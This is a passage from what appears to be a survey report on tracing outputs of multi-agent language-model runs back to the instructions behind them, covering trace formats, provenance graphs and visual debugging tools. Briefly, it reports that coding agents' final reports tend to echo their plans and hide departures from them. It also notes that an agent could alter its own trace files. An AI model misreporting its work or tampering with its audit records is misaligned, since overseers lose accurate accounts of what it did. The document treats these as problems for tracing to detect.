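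AutoAgents required numbered steps and a list of the agents in each one. It had no infinite loops, but content from earlier steps still went missing. A list of steps sets the order of work but doesn't necessarily specify what to carry forward. AgentCoord's key objects do specify this, at least in the plan, but its users still found that content from earlier steps went missing.

People without programming skills can read and edit structured text. Docker, for example, documents an open-source framework in which users define a team of agents by giving each one a role and instructions. Its sample team for finding bugs has a main agent with the description "Bug investigator". This divides the specification by agent, so a user can trace an agent's output directly to that agent's instructions. But the same instructions may apply to many steps, and the link doesn't show which part of them mattered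 at each step.

*FlowForge* (Hao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) has the user build a diagram of the team at three levels, much like AgentCoord's stages. The user first divides the task, then assigns agents to each part, and finally adjusts each agent's prompt, tools and data. FlowForge converts the finished diagram into code that runs the team in LangGraph, a programming framework that represents agent teams as graphs. The arrows in FlowForge's diagram connect subtasks, while AgentCoord's lines also pass through named objects such as the character list, which gives the user more to check when tracing a fault like the missing characters.

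Nine people used both FlowForge and LangGraph Studio, a visual tool for building the same kind of team. They took 9.9 minutes on average to build and run a first workflow in FlowForge and 18.0 in LangGraph Studio, counting 25 minutes for anyone who didn't finish. Their later changes matter more for tracing. In LangGraph Studio they revised only the prompts of individual agents, while in FlowForge eight of the nine tried other ways of dividing the task.

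This suggests that people look for faults in the parts of a specification that their tool shows them. A user who sees only prompts may keep rewording one when the real problem is a missing step. The evidence is indirect, because FlowForge also suggested alternatives at each level, and the study asked people to design workflows rather than find the cause of a bad result.

In a workflow defined in code, the program can fix the order of steps and the conditions for moving between them. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) separates such a system into three graphs. The component graph shows the agents and tools and which of them can access which. The workflow graph contains the steps and the conditions for moving between them. The search graph records the states and branches of the actual run. Zhang compares the three graphs to a program's variable declarations, its logic and its state while running.

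Zhang's example is a web agent with two steps. "Action" chooses what to do in the browser and repeats until the variable "has_result" allows the run to move on. "Finish" then reads the history of "Action" and writes the answer. If the agent stops searching too early, a developer can look up the variable's value and the condition that used it. MyAG's dashboard shows these values next to the three graphs and a tree of the steps in the run. The developer can also read the code that prepares each model input, which leaves less doubt than in AgentCoord about what the model received.

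But the steps still contain prompts in ordinary prose. The graph can show that the run moved to "Finish" because of the value of "has_result", but not which sentence in the prompt led the model to decide that it had a result. Code also excludes many of the users AgentCoord was meant for. Zhang tested MyAG's performance and running costs but did not study whether people could use the dashboard to find faults.

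With code, it is also possible to trace why something didn't happen, which is difficult with prose. *MAS-Lab* (2026) describes a framework that interprets each trace against a versioned specification of the agents' identities, capabilities and constraints. If a rule prevents an agent from using a tool, the trace contains that decision, so nobody has to infer it from a gap in the log. This works for rules that a program enforces, but it would not explain why a character is missing from a story, since no such rule excluded the character.

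Even in code, a developer may let the model assign the work. *Coordination capabilities*, from the documentation for the Akka programming framework, explains how a developer declares which agents a coordinator may delegate to. The framework provides a tool for each permitted combination of agent and task type, and the model picks one when it delegates. A delegated result can be reliably linked to the declaration that permitted it, but the reason for that delegation lies in what the model read and wrote during the run.

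### When the plan changes during the run

AgentCoord and FlowForge both fix the structure before the run. Pan and colleagues describe a literature search in which one agent finds a paper that interests the user. The user then wants one group of agents to discuss the paper and another to look into its authors, but AgentCoord cannot add these tasks during a run. Other teams do replan, as Magentic-One does when it stalls, so a result may come from a step that is no longer in the current plan.

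Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far coding agents depart from their plans. They sorted planned and executed steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated the divergence between them:

Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

P is the sequence of planned steps, |P| is the number of steps in it, and L is the sequence of logged steps. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but instead reads the file, runs the tests and then edits. The longest shared series has two steps, so the divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, even though the agent carried out every planned step.

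Across 2,646 sessions, the average divergence was 0.357, and agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps. These figures are rough. A language model extracted the plans, and a check by hand found that about a fifth of the extracted steps weren't in the agent's text, so some "abandoned" steps were probably never planned. But a plan to edit one file counts as fulfilled if the agent edits a different one, which makes agents look more faithful to their plans than they were. All the sessions involved coding, so the figures may differ for other kinds of work.

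Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code later when the agent had departed far from the plan, so departing from the plan was not a sign of bad work. An interface that marked every departure as an error would lead users to check many harmless steps.

Seeing where a run departed from its plan is still useful, because the agent's final report may hide the departures. The further a run had moved from its plan, the more closely the report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend showing which planned steps have a matching executed step and which executed steps were not in any plan. A result from an unplanned step has no declared link to the original plan, so the interface should show that gap instead of attaching the result to the nearest planned step.

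The interface also has to keep old plans. *Plover* (2026) presents a tool for agents that operate graphical software. Users can edit and approve the plan before and during the run, and a "provenance bar" shows successive revisions as branches. According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), Plover also keeps completed steps as a history that later revisions can't alter. A result can then stay linked to the step that produced it, even if the latest plan no longer includes that step.

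In the missing-characters example, suppose the user adds the character list to the important inputs of action 1. Without such a history, the interface could show the corrected strategy next to the old story. A line would then connect the story to the list, although the strategy that produced the story had no such connection. Anyone who opened the project later would conclude that the agent had ignored the list.

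Even a complete history of plans may mark a step as complete when the agent failed to make the required change or altered protected information. *Task-State Governance* distinguishes between checking the state of a plan and checking the application that the agent was supposed to change. Its design inspects the application again to check for both failures.

A line linking two versions of a plan does not show which assumptions carried over. A user who traces a bad result to a step in the latest plan should therefore check the earlier plans for the same false assumption.

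## Recording inputs, outputs and the instructions behind them

AgentCoord's declared inputs don't show whether the writing agent received the character list, so someone tracing why Mara and Teo are missing needs a copy of the text sent in that agent's model call. Software has to save that text during the run, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

### How software builds a trace

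Developers usually record a run by putting wrappers or hooks around the functions that call models and tools. When a step begins, this code opens a span, gives it an identifier, and records the start time and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. When the step ends, the code adds the end time, the outcome and, if the settings allow, the input and output.

Each model call, tool call and delegation gets its own span. In a model call, the software sends a prompt and receives either text or a request to use a tool. The span for the resulting tool call contains the arguments and the result, and the result usually appears again in the input to the next model call. A delegation opens a span for the second agent under the first agent's span, and everything the second agent does goes under that new span.

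The second agent may run in another program or on another machine, so the first program has to send its identifiers along with the work. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes agent software that does this with the standard "traceparent" message header, which lets the whole run appear as one tree. If a program drops the header, the second agent's steps form a separate trace, and the user may never find them.

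A tool may also miss the second agent completely. Before Anthropic added its own trace export in October 2026, LangChain documented a tracing tool for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service. The tool recorded only a session's top-level events, because the subagents' events came through a separate stream.

### What OpenTelemetry's conventions cover

Conventions give these spans common names, so one program can read traces written by another. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers creating an agent, invoking it, calling a model, executing a tool and retrieving documents. OpenTelemetry later added a span for invoking a whole workflow.

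A span for invoking an agent must name the operation and the model provider. It should also include the agent's name, identifier, version and description when these are available. Token counts, the temperature setting and the reason the model stopped are recommended.

The two most important attributes for tracing an instruction are the system instructions and the input messages, which contain the chat history the model received. Both are "Opt-In", so a tool can fully follow the conventions without recording either. A developer who turns on tracing and keeps the default settings may find after a bad run that the trace has timings and token counts but no instructions.

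When a tool does record the instructions, it can store them as a list of parts. In one of OpenTelemetry's examples, a translation agent's instructions have two parts, "You are a language translator" and a sentence about translating English into French. A developer could put each clause in its own part, but the parts in the example have only a type and content, so the trace has no stable identifier for matching old clauses to new ones if someone later rewords or reorders them.

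The conventions are still changing. Earlier versions stored each message as a separate event, and according to the database company Greptime (2026), long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search and connect. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August, as Boyu Wang (2026) reports. Anyone who stores traces for later comparison should therefore also record which version of the conventions the traces follow.

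### What OpenAI and Anthropic record

OpenAI's tracing is on by default. It records each session as a series of turns, each made up of steps. A follow-up message starts a new turn in the same session. Users can inspect the agents' instructions, the models' inputs and outputs, and the arguments and result of each tool call.

Two details could mislead someone looking for a cause. When an agent uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, the response appears in the panel for the call. The separate result panel can be empty, so a user who checks only that panel might conclude that the tool returned nothing. OpenAI builds the trace after the turn ends, so an export requested too early will be incomplete.

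Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a similar export in public beta on 14 October 2026. It covers Managed Agents, direct calls to Claude models and Anthropic's programming kits. The export sends every agent turn, model call and tool use to the customer's chosen monitoring tool as a standard trace with "latency, tokens, and IDs". The announcement doesn't list prompts or instructions among the contents, and the conventions the export follows make them optional. A developer who wants to trace results to clauses should check a sample trace for the prompt text before relying on the export.

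Anthropic's other products record different things. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's traces link each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions it triggers. But Fiddler, a monitoring vendor that imports these traces, says the spans lack the model's responses and the tools' inputs and outputs. Honeycomb, another vendor, says they also lack agent names. By contrast, Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* describes an export for Claude in Microsoft Office programs that includes prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents.

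### Why a tree is not enough

In OpenAI's example trace, the items directly under the root agent include its six model responses, two tool calls and the two subagents those calls started. The tree shows that the root agent started Subagent A, but not which response contained the instruction. A user has to open the responses until they find the one whose output contains that tool call, which in this case is the first.

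Subagent B also made a call named "send_input_call", which presumably passed text to another agent. The tree shows this call as a step of Subagent B, with no branch to the recipient, so the user would have to open the call and look for the recipient in its arguments.

These gaps arise because each step in a tree has only one parent, but a text usually has several sources. The draft of the story draws on the plot, the character list, a role description and an instruction. The writing step's parent is whatever started it, which may have contributed no text to the draft. The step that produced the character list finished long before the writing began, so it isn't the parent.

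OpenTelemetry also lets developers add links between spans, separate from the tree, so the writing step could point back to the step that made the character list. But these links connect whole steps and can't connect a particular result to a clause of the specification.

### Provenance graphs

In a provenance graph, a node can have more than one parent, and each text has its own node. The usual starting point is PROV-DM, a general model of provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It describes entities, such as files and texts; activities, which use entities and generate new ones; and agents, which are responsible for activities and can be people, organisations or programs.

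Each edge has a type. In the story example, "used" edges connect the writing activity to the plot and the character list, and a "wasGeneratedBy" edge connects the draft to the activity. Another type, "wasDerivedFrom", connects one entity directly to another. PROV does not allow software to infer a "wasDerivedFrom" edge from the other two types. An activity may use a character list and generate a draft that isn't based on it, so the derivation has to be established some other way.

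PROV can also record instructions. The association between an agent and an activity can include a "plan", an entity that describes the intended steps. The standard doesn't specify what a plan must contain, so a developer could use a separate entity for every clause or a single one for an entire system prompt, and both graphs would be valid.

PROV-AGENT extends this model to language-model agents, mainly for scientific workflows that mix agents with ordinary programs. It records prompts and responses as entities in the same graph as the workflow's data. Someone who finds a wrong number can trace it back to the response that contained it, the prompt for that response, and the earlier agent's output that went into the prompt. But each prompt is a single entity, so the graph doesn't show which part of the prompt led to the error.

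### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works and proposes a common framework for such graphs. Each node is either an "evidence unit", such as a document, message or claim, or an "execution unit", such as a tool call or delegation. The nodes are connected by nine types of relation, which cover meaning, derivation, cause and procedure.

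Each relation also has an origin, which describes how its record came about. This can separate recorded links from inferred ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their survey with related surveys, none of which treated origin as a dimension.

The framework distinguishes influencing a result from supporting it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. An output can also take content from a source that doesn't support it, which the survey calls an "attributable hallucination". A citation to that source would correctly identify where the content came from but would not support the claim.

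Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore describe two views of a run. The process view contains every relation. The support view keeps support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation relations but leaves out causal and procedural ones. It also adds a "candidate" link where content may have flowed from a source to a claim without any recorded support. Two quite different runs can have the same support view, so nobody can reconstruct a run from it.

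Someone who wants to know which instruction to change needs the process view. An instruction such as "Make the draft more vivid" may account for half the adjectives in a story, but it isn't evidence for anything in the story, so an interface that displays only sources and citations could easily omit it. The support view is more useful for other questions, such as whether a research team's report is accurate.

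The survey identifies three gaps in existing work:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as debugging, safety and auditing.
- None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that it catalogues evaluates the complete provenance chain.
- Few systems report any protection against later changes to a trace.

The evidence for the second gap is better than for the first, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues calculated the benchmark ratings by a fixed rule, while their table of systems lists only each system's main use and may miss others. They found works by following citations from 15 chosen ones, and no second person independently checked the coding. The second gap matters most to anyone choosing a tool, because none of the catalogued tests can confirm a vendor's claim that its tool traces a run from end to end.

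### A minimal record for tracing clauses

To make a result traceable to a clause, software can store, for every model call, the identifiers of the clauses in force, the specification version, the exact assembled prompt, the identifiers of the inputs, the step that made the call, and the output.

For example, suppose the user has corrected the faulty strategy for the story. Action 1 now lists the character list among its important inputs, and its instruction tells the agent to use the people on it. The user runs the team again, and the first draft still contains neither Mara nor Teo. The record for action 1, with invented values, might look like this:

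| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause identifiers | R1 to R4 (Isabella's role); D1 "Write a first draft that follows the plot"; D2 "Use the people on the character list, with their names" |
| Specification version | 2, saved after the user's correction |
| Prompt as assembled | R1 to R4, D1, D2, the full plot, then the heading "Character list" with nothing under it |
| Identifiers of inputs | plot-1, characters-1 |
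| Producing step | Run 2, action 1, model call 1 |
| Output | draft-2, full text |

The version number shows that the team was no longer working from the old strategy. The prompt contains D2, so the agent received the new instruction. But the character list in the prompt is empty, even though the record includes it among the inputs. The software apparently failed to insert the text, so rewording D2 again would not help. Without the exact prompt, the user would see only the instruction and the input's identifier, and would probably conclude that the agent had ignored both.

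To maintain clause identifiers, the software has to store the clauses separately until it builds the prompt, then record where each one starts and ends in the finished text. This is easy when a program fills in a template, as it can for the user's layer of the specification.

In the agents' layer, clauses don't exist until an agent writes them. The software can give each new clause an identifier and record which model call produced it. If an orchestrator tells a subagent to "keep the cast small", the record links that clause to the orchestrator's call and to all the clauses in its prompt. It won't show that the orchestrator was paraphrasing the user's request for a short story.

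### Which fields common tools omit

The standard fields in OpenTelemetry's conventions and OpenAI's tracing cover only part of this record:

| Field | OpenTelemetry | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clause identifier | None | None |
| Specification version | Agent version, if available | None; the agent's instructions may appear in full |
| Prompt as assembled | Opt-in, with system instructions separate from messages | Input under each response, instructions under the agent |
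| Identifiers of inputs | Data source, but not each text used | None for each text used |
| Producing step | Yes | Yes |
| Output | Opt-in | Yes, when recorded |

The agent version is the closest standard field to a specification version, but it identifies only one agent. The goal or the plan might change without changing any agent's version. The company TinyFish similarly criticises the conventions' attributes for identifying the software that ran but not who authorised the work or under what constraints. An instruction from a user could therefore look much like one from another agent in a trace.

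Even when a tool records all the text, it may split the prompt between two places, as OpenAI's tracing does. A reader can combine the two parts, but must assume that the instructions never changed and that nothing else went into the prompt. The open-source agent OpenClaw comes closer to recording how the prompt was put together, because its tracing plugin has a span for assembling the context, as AAIF describes.

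Researchers have also paid little attention to these fields. Wang, Sun and colleagues compare logging methods on ten criteria, including whether they record inputs and results, reasoning, permissions and messages between agents. None of the ten covers whether a log identifies the clause or the version of the specification behind a step. Developers can record this information themselves in custom attributes, which OpenTelemetry allows on any span, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them.

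### Full or selective capture

Recording every prompt in full takes far more space than recording the outputs. The three agents in OpenAI's example read 249,769 tokens and wrote 2,699 in a single short turn. A token is a short piece of text, roughly four characters in English, so the inputs come to about one megabyte and the outputs to about 11 kilobytes, a ratio of more than 90 to 1. At 10,000 such turns a day, the prompts would fill about 10 gigabytes a day.

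Much of that text is probably repeated, because each new prompt typically includes the conversation so far. Software can save space by storing each distinct text once and recording each prompt as an ordered list of identifiers. This preserves the exact wording as long as nobody edits or deletes a stored text that an old prompt refers to.

Other ways of saving space make tracing harder. CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes the output of coding agents as expensive to store and impossible to make sense of in *Filtering and reducing AI agent telemetry with the OpenTelemetry Collector* (2026), and recommends filtering the data on its way to storage. Honeycomb advises against sampling (keeping only a fraction of the traces). Honeycomb sells storage for traces, but its advice makes sense for this purpose because a user who wants to explain one odd result needs the trace of that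 particular run.

Sampling also tends to happen too early. Under OpenTelemetry, tools should supply a few attributes at the start of a span, including the operation, provider and model, because they can matter for sampling decisions. None of these attributes shows whether the result will be wrong. A better compromise would be to record everything and, after a few weeks, delete the full texts of runs that nobody has questioned.

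### Private data in traces

Prompts often contain customers' messages, company documents or medical details, and a trace copies them into another system. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* explains that OpenTelemetry's instrumentation records message text only on request for this reason. The default protects privacy, but it omits the field that would have solved the problem of the missing characters.

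One solution is to keep the text where the customer controls it. Anthropic's export for office programs sends prompts and tool results to a collector that the customer operates, so the customer decides how long to keep them and how to encrypt them. Some people who can read the traces may still lack permission to read the original documents.

Another option is to record the instructions in full and replace private inputs with identifiers. This works fairly well for the user's layer, where a role description rarely contains personal data. It is less reliable for the agents' layer, because an orchestrator may copy a patient's name or a customer's complaint into the instruction it sends.

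Software can also store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text, instead of the text itself. Two matching hashes show that an agent received the same document as before, without revealing its contents. Hashes protect short texts such as names poorly, since anyone can calculate the hashes of likely names and compare them. They also would not help with the empty character list unless the user already had the expected prompt for comparison.

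### Protection against later changes

A trace is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it after the run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call protection against this "trace assurance", the subject of their third gap. A tamper-evident trace makes changes detectable, for example by including in each record the hash of the record before it, so that altering one record breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole file could recalculate every later hash, so a copy of the latest hash has to be kept elsewhere.

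An attested trace adds a signature from a trusted party or device, confirming which software produced the records. Neither method can establish that the records were accurate when they were written. If the recording code saves a prompt's template instead of the finished prompt, the chain will preserve the wrong text.

Where the software records the prompt also matters. Wang, Sun and colleagues distinguish recording inside the agent's own program from intercepting messages at its boundary, such as at a gateway between the agent and the model. A recorder inside the program can record the clause identifiers, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine might be able to change the recorder's files. A gateway on another machine is harder for the agent to reach and can capture the prompt exactly as the program sends it, but without the clause identifiers. A team that needs reliable evidence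 could record in both places and compare the hashes of the two prompts.

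## Arranging a long run as a flowchart, a timeline or layered summaries

A complete record of a run contains far more text than anyone will read, so an interface designer has to decide what the user sees first. Most designs draw the run as a graph, arrange it on a timeline, or summarise it in layers that the user can open. In the story with the missing characters, a graph could show whether the character list went into the first draft. A timeline could show whether anyone checked the draft after the last revision, and a layered summary could show whether the team considered the writing step finished.

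Software can draw several of these views from one trace. OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* describes a monitoring tool that shows the same run as a graph, a tree and a timeline. Selecting a step in one view highlights it in the others. The graph's arrows run from each parent span to its children, so, like the tree, they show which step started another, not where a text came from.

### A flowchart based on the configuration

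XAgen, the tool by Wang, Koh and colleagues, draws a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools. It works with CrewAI, a framework in which developers describe agents and tasks in configuration files. XAgen reads these files to draw the boxes. During the run, it searches the terminal output for known text patterns and activates the matching box as each event arrives. It also stores the events so the user can replay the run.

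The boxes therefore come from the specification, and the activity shown in them comes from the log. A user who clicks a box sees the prompt configuration, the tool calls, the agent's stated reasons and the output in one panel. Like AgentCoord's linked views, this lets the user quickly trace a bad output to the text behind it. The user can edit that text in the same panel and run the team again, and XAgen keeps time-stamped backups of the old files.

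Pattern matching works only for events that the framework prints, and a change in the output format could break it. The flowchart also has no box for ordinary code between two agents, although one interviewee had trouble telling whether such code or the agent was at fault.

When a task finishes, an LLM judge compares its output with the task description and the expected output, taking into account any expert feedback on earlier attempts. It answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" and gives a short reason. XAgen scores these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5 and displays a moving average over several runs as a ring on the box.

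A task can have a low average even if its instruction is good. The judge's prompt doesn't include the inputs the agent received, so if the character list arrives empty, the writing task fails the test because of a fault elsewhere. The average can also include runs from before the user's latest edit, which used an older version of the instruction.

Eight employees of the researchers' organisation tried XAgen and, for comparison, raw logs with AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard. They had 20 minutes per session to improve a workflow that the researchers had deliberately configured badly. One workflow produced a web page without its styling. The other wrote a related-work section for an academic paper, with a summary table that listed little besides authors, years and links.

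Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and the flowchart was their favorite feature. Several complained that the outputs were still dense text. Some copied wording from the judge's reasons into their prompts, and one found the judge's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own".

All of this evidence is subjective. The researchers set up the faulty configurations themselves, so they could have counted how often participants found the responsible text, but they collected only ratings. They plan to measure how long people take to identify an error and how accurately they correct it, and to remove one feature at a time to see which ones help.

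### Graphs built from the run

A flowchart based on configuration files can't include steps that the agents invent as they work. Software has to build the graph from the run itself to show those steps, and its designers have to decide what counts as a step and what an arrow means.

*Graph View* (Kabardin, 2026) describes two ways the tracing platform Langfuse draws repeated steps in a run. The aggregated graph merges steps that share a name into one node with a counter, and it draws loops as cycles. The expanded graph gives every call its own node. The aggregated graph makes it easier to notice that a team repeated a loop nine times. Someone tracing one result needs the expanded graph, because three calls with the same name may each have received a different instruction. The arrows in both graphs show only how the run moved from step to step.

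*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph whose arrows show what each step depends on. An agent doing scientific research reports each finished subtask to a second model, the monitor. The monitor writes a node with a description, a list of the files produced and the identifiers of the node's parents. Its prompt defines parents as "logical research justification, NOT chronological execution order". A program then rejects the node if a parent doesn't exist or if the node would create a cycle. Otherwise, it adds the node to a record that nobody can edit afterwards.

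These checks guarantee that the graph is well formed, but the monitor can still choose the wrong parent. Gao and colleagues asked five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology to reproduce published research with the system and count the errors in the resulting graphs. Across seven cases, the experts judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 arrows correct.

The figure for arrows probably makes the system look better than it is, because the 125 are unlikely to include arrows that the monitor missed. Gao and colleagues found that the monitor sometimes left out set-up steps or literature reviews as parents of later experiments, and sometimes left experiments unconnected to the final report. A user tracing the report backwards would never reach those unconnected experiments. In long runs, the monitor also attached new lines of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments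 look like a sequence.

The experts gave the graph 4.29 out of 5 for usability, against 2.51 for reading the raw dialogue, logs and source code. The 2.51 average includes a score of 0.8, although the scale starts at 1, so the exact gap is doubtful. The largest graph, with 23 nodes, got 2 for both usability and interpretability, but a graph with 21 nodes got 4 and 5, so size alone doesn't explain the low scores. Still, users can't collapse parts of a graph, and Gao and colleagues expect difficulties with runs of several hundred nodes.

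The method also depends on the agent reporting its own work, and in a team, several agents have to do so. A late report usually only delays a node, but a skipped one leaves a gap. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for brain research in which each major agent calls Graph of Trace after completing a subtask and reports what it produced. The report doesn't have to include the instruction the agent was following, so a user can trace a result to a subtask but may not be able to trace it any further back.

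*AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the log into a graph after the run, so the agents don't need to report anything. The software first numbers the lines of the log. It divides a long log into overlapping windows, has the model extract a small graph from each, and merges the results. Nodes can be agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs or people. The arrows have types such as "consumed by", "assigned to" and "produces".

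Every node and arrow keeps the numbers of the log lines that support it, and a button opens those lines. Suppose the graph contains an arrow from the character list to the agent Isabella. The user presses the button, finds a line that names the list but doesn't include its contents, and knows the arrow is misleading. Without the line numbers, the user would have to search the whole log to find this out.

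If the model overlooks a connection, however, the graph has no arrow for the user to click, so the line numbers don't help. AgentGraph can suggest a clearer wording for a vague prompt and open the lines it based the suggestion on, which makes it more useful than a graph of subtasks for finding instructions. But Wu, Cho and colleagues report neither a user study nor a measurement of how accurate the extracted graphs are.

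**AgentTrails.** An interface that draws every arrow alike makes a guess look as reliable as a record. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, avoid this by keeping track of the evidence for each arrow. Their software collects strings that identify each output, such as a file name, a web address or a storage identifier. It draws an exact connection when one of these strings appears in a later tool call:

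eⱼ → aᵢ if K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(argsᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i

Here eⱼ is an output of call j, aᵢ is a later call, K(eⱼ) is the set of strings that identify the output, and refs(argsᵢ) is the set of references in the later call's arguments. The software connects eⱼ to aᵢ if the two sets share at least one string and the output comes first. For example, it connects a call that saves "characters.txt" to a later call that opens "characters.txt".

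Shared values, search terms or column names are weaker evidence of a connection, so the software stores the connections they suggest only as candidates. A language model may then propose changes to the graph, and the software accepts those that refer to existing nodes and respect the order of events. The user can still tell the exact connections, the candidates and the model's changes apart. Only the exact connections are close to recorded links, and the rest are inferred.

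Exact matching can easily miss a connection when an agent changes the text it passes on. For example, if an agent reads the names in the character list but types only "the two siblings" into its next call, there is no identifying string to match. Wu, Castelo and colleagues have marked 234 correct connections in 10 traces by hand to measure such errors, but they have not yet published a full evaluation.

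AgentTrails can also combine several runs of the same task into one graph. It compares tool calls by their tools, inputs, outputs and position in the graph, then merges those that seem to have the same role. In an example from gene analysis, the highest-scoring of three runs went directly from the data to the result, while the other two made extra calls. Wu, Castelo and colleagues suggest that such extra calls could be removed or corrected in the prompt. The graph contains only tool calls and the data passed between them, so the user would have to look elsewhere for the prompt.

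### Timelines

A timeline is most useful for questions about order, such as whether an agent read a file before changing it. *Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) presents one for a single coding agent. Each rectangle stands for one model response and the tool calls it triggered. The top row shows the whole run, and four more rows highlight discovery, reading, writing and execution, with everything else in grey.

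Simple rules assign these labels based on command and tool names. For example, "find" counts as discovery and a test command counts as execution. The rectangles show only order, so a step that took ten minutes looks the same as one that took a second. Below them, a graph separates the tokens the model wrote from those its tools returned.

Kawamoto and colleagues ran the agent ten times on each of two real software bugs, with the same prompt and environment every time. For a bug in the photo application Immich, they compared two runs that attempted similar repairs. In one, the agent repeatedly edited the code and then tested it, while in the other it made several edits and never tested them. They suggest prompting the agent to identify the right test early and run it after editing.

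Both runs had the same prompt, so its wording alone can't explain why only one agent tested its work. The prompt's instruction to test was either missing or too weak. Such a problem is hard to find by following arrows backwards from a result, because there may be no text for an arrow to point to. Comparing the order of steps in two runs makes it visible.

The other bug was in the data-analysis program Metabase. Two of the runs used many tokens, one because the agent wrote a long passage in which it kept reconsidering how to make the repair, and the other because the agent read large files. Telling the agent to choose one approach and continue might help with the first problem, and telling it to read only the relevant part of a file might help with the second.

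The evidence consists of selected runs by one agent on two tasks. Nobody has checked the accuracy of the labels or tested the timeline with users. A version for teams would need at least one set of rows per agent, and it still would not show what the agents passed to each other.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface with a timeline that shows how long each activity took, next to a feed that separates reasoning, tool requests and tool responses. Eight people each answered 14 or 15 questions with known answers about one run in AgentGUI and about another in an existing dashboard. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one very low score with the dashboard widened the accuracy gap.

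Correct answers are better evidence than ratings, even when only eight people gave them. But the questions covered things like what the agent did, how it spent its time and which files it produced. Someone can answer them all correctly without knowing which instruction led to a file.

*AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, combines a timeline with a search for causes. It is designed for simulated societies, in which language-model agents live together in a virtual town and have no joint product to deliver. Users of these simulations want to know why an agent behaved as it did. AgentLens draws each agent as a coloured curve, with time running from left to right and the agent's location on the vertical axis. Curves move closer together when agents interact.

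One agent's morning can contain thousands of moments, so the software divides it into longer stretches. A language model describes each moment briefly, and an embedding model converts each description into 1,536 numbers, such that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then looks for points where the meaning changes. With the similarity measure that Lu and colleagues use, the cost of a stretch can be written as:

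c = n × (1 − m)

Here n is the number of moments in the stretch and m is the average similarity over all pairs of descriptions, including each one paired with itself. The benefit of splitting a stretch is the cost of the whole minus the costs of its two parts. Suppose an agent writes for two moments and then cooks for two, the descriptions within each pair are identical, and the similarity between writing and cooking is 0. The whole stretch has n = 4 and m = 0.5, so its cost is 2. Each half has m = 1 and a cost of 0. The benefit of splitting is 2, so the algorithm places a boundary between writing and cooking.

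In one example, the software divided 4,000 moments of a writer's morning into five stretches. When the user zooms in on a stretch, such as "dedicated writing", the software divides it again. Brief events, such as forming a single memory, disappear into the stretch around them. This keeps the summary readable, but it could also hide an instruction that an agent received in passing.

AgentLens uses two kinds of evidence to find possible causes of an agent's action. Sometimes the log records that the agent retrieved a particular memory before acting. Otherwise, the software compares the text of the action with the texts of earlier ones and proposes every earlier action whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Links based on similarity are only inferred, because two conversations about the same party will resemble each other whether or not one led to the other.

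AgentLens also lets users trace a decision back to the agent's instructions. In one scenario, an agent named Sam overhears Isabella and Giorgio discussing a Valentine's Day party but doesn't join them. The user opens Sam's decision and reads the prompt behind it, which includes the facts that Sam is Isabella's friend and that he doesn't know Giorgio well. The friendship is a reason to join the conversation, while not knowing Giorgio well is a reason to stay out of it. The record links both facts to the decision but doesn't show how much either mattered.

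Lu and colleagues gave 14 people timed tasks using AgentLens and using a replay of the town with plain text. On the harder of two questions about the cause of a behaviour, participants averaged 51 seconds with AgentLens and 181 seconds with the replay, and more than 42% failed to answer with the replay. Nine participants traced how a piece of news spread through the town, a task that nearly all considered impossible without AgentLens.

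Participants rated how expected and credible the cause tracing was at 4.00 out of 5, a good score but the lowest of the eight in the questionnaire. The language models of that time are long out of date. Better models might write better descriptions, but similarity between texts would still be weak evidence of a cause.

### DiLLS and its three layers

A developer whose agent team has replanned twice may first want to know which plan failed, and only later what a particular agent did. DiLLS, by Sheng and colleagues, supports this kind of search by organising a run into three levels adapted from activity theory, a psychological account of how people work. In the paper's example, organising a volunteer event is an activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action, and sending an email is an operation. In DiLLS, the activity is the whole attempt to answer the user's question, an action is one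 step of a plan, and an operation is a single piece of work by one agent.

Ordinary logs lack much of the information for the upper levels, so DiLLS uses structured prompts to get it from the orchestrator. The orchestrator explains why a plan failed and how it will revise the plan, gives the status of each action, and assesses whether the team is making progress. Sheng and colleagues adapted these prompts from Magentic-One, whose Orchestrator already answers similar questions as it works. In a separate step, DiLLS summarises the purpose and result of each operation.

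**The table of plans.** The top level is a table with one row for every action in every plan. The simplified rows below are invented, but they follow a question from the study that asked the agents to compare numbers in the first table of a 2001 article:

| Plan | Action | Status | Agents | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
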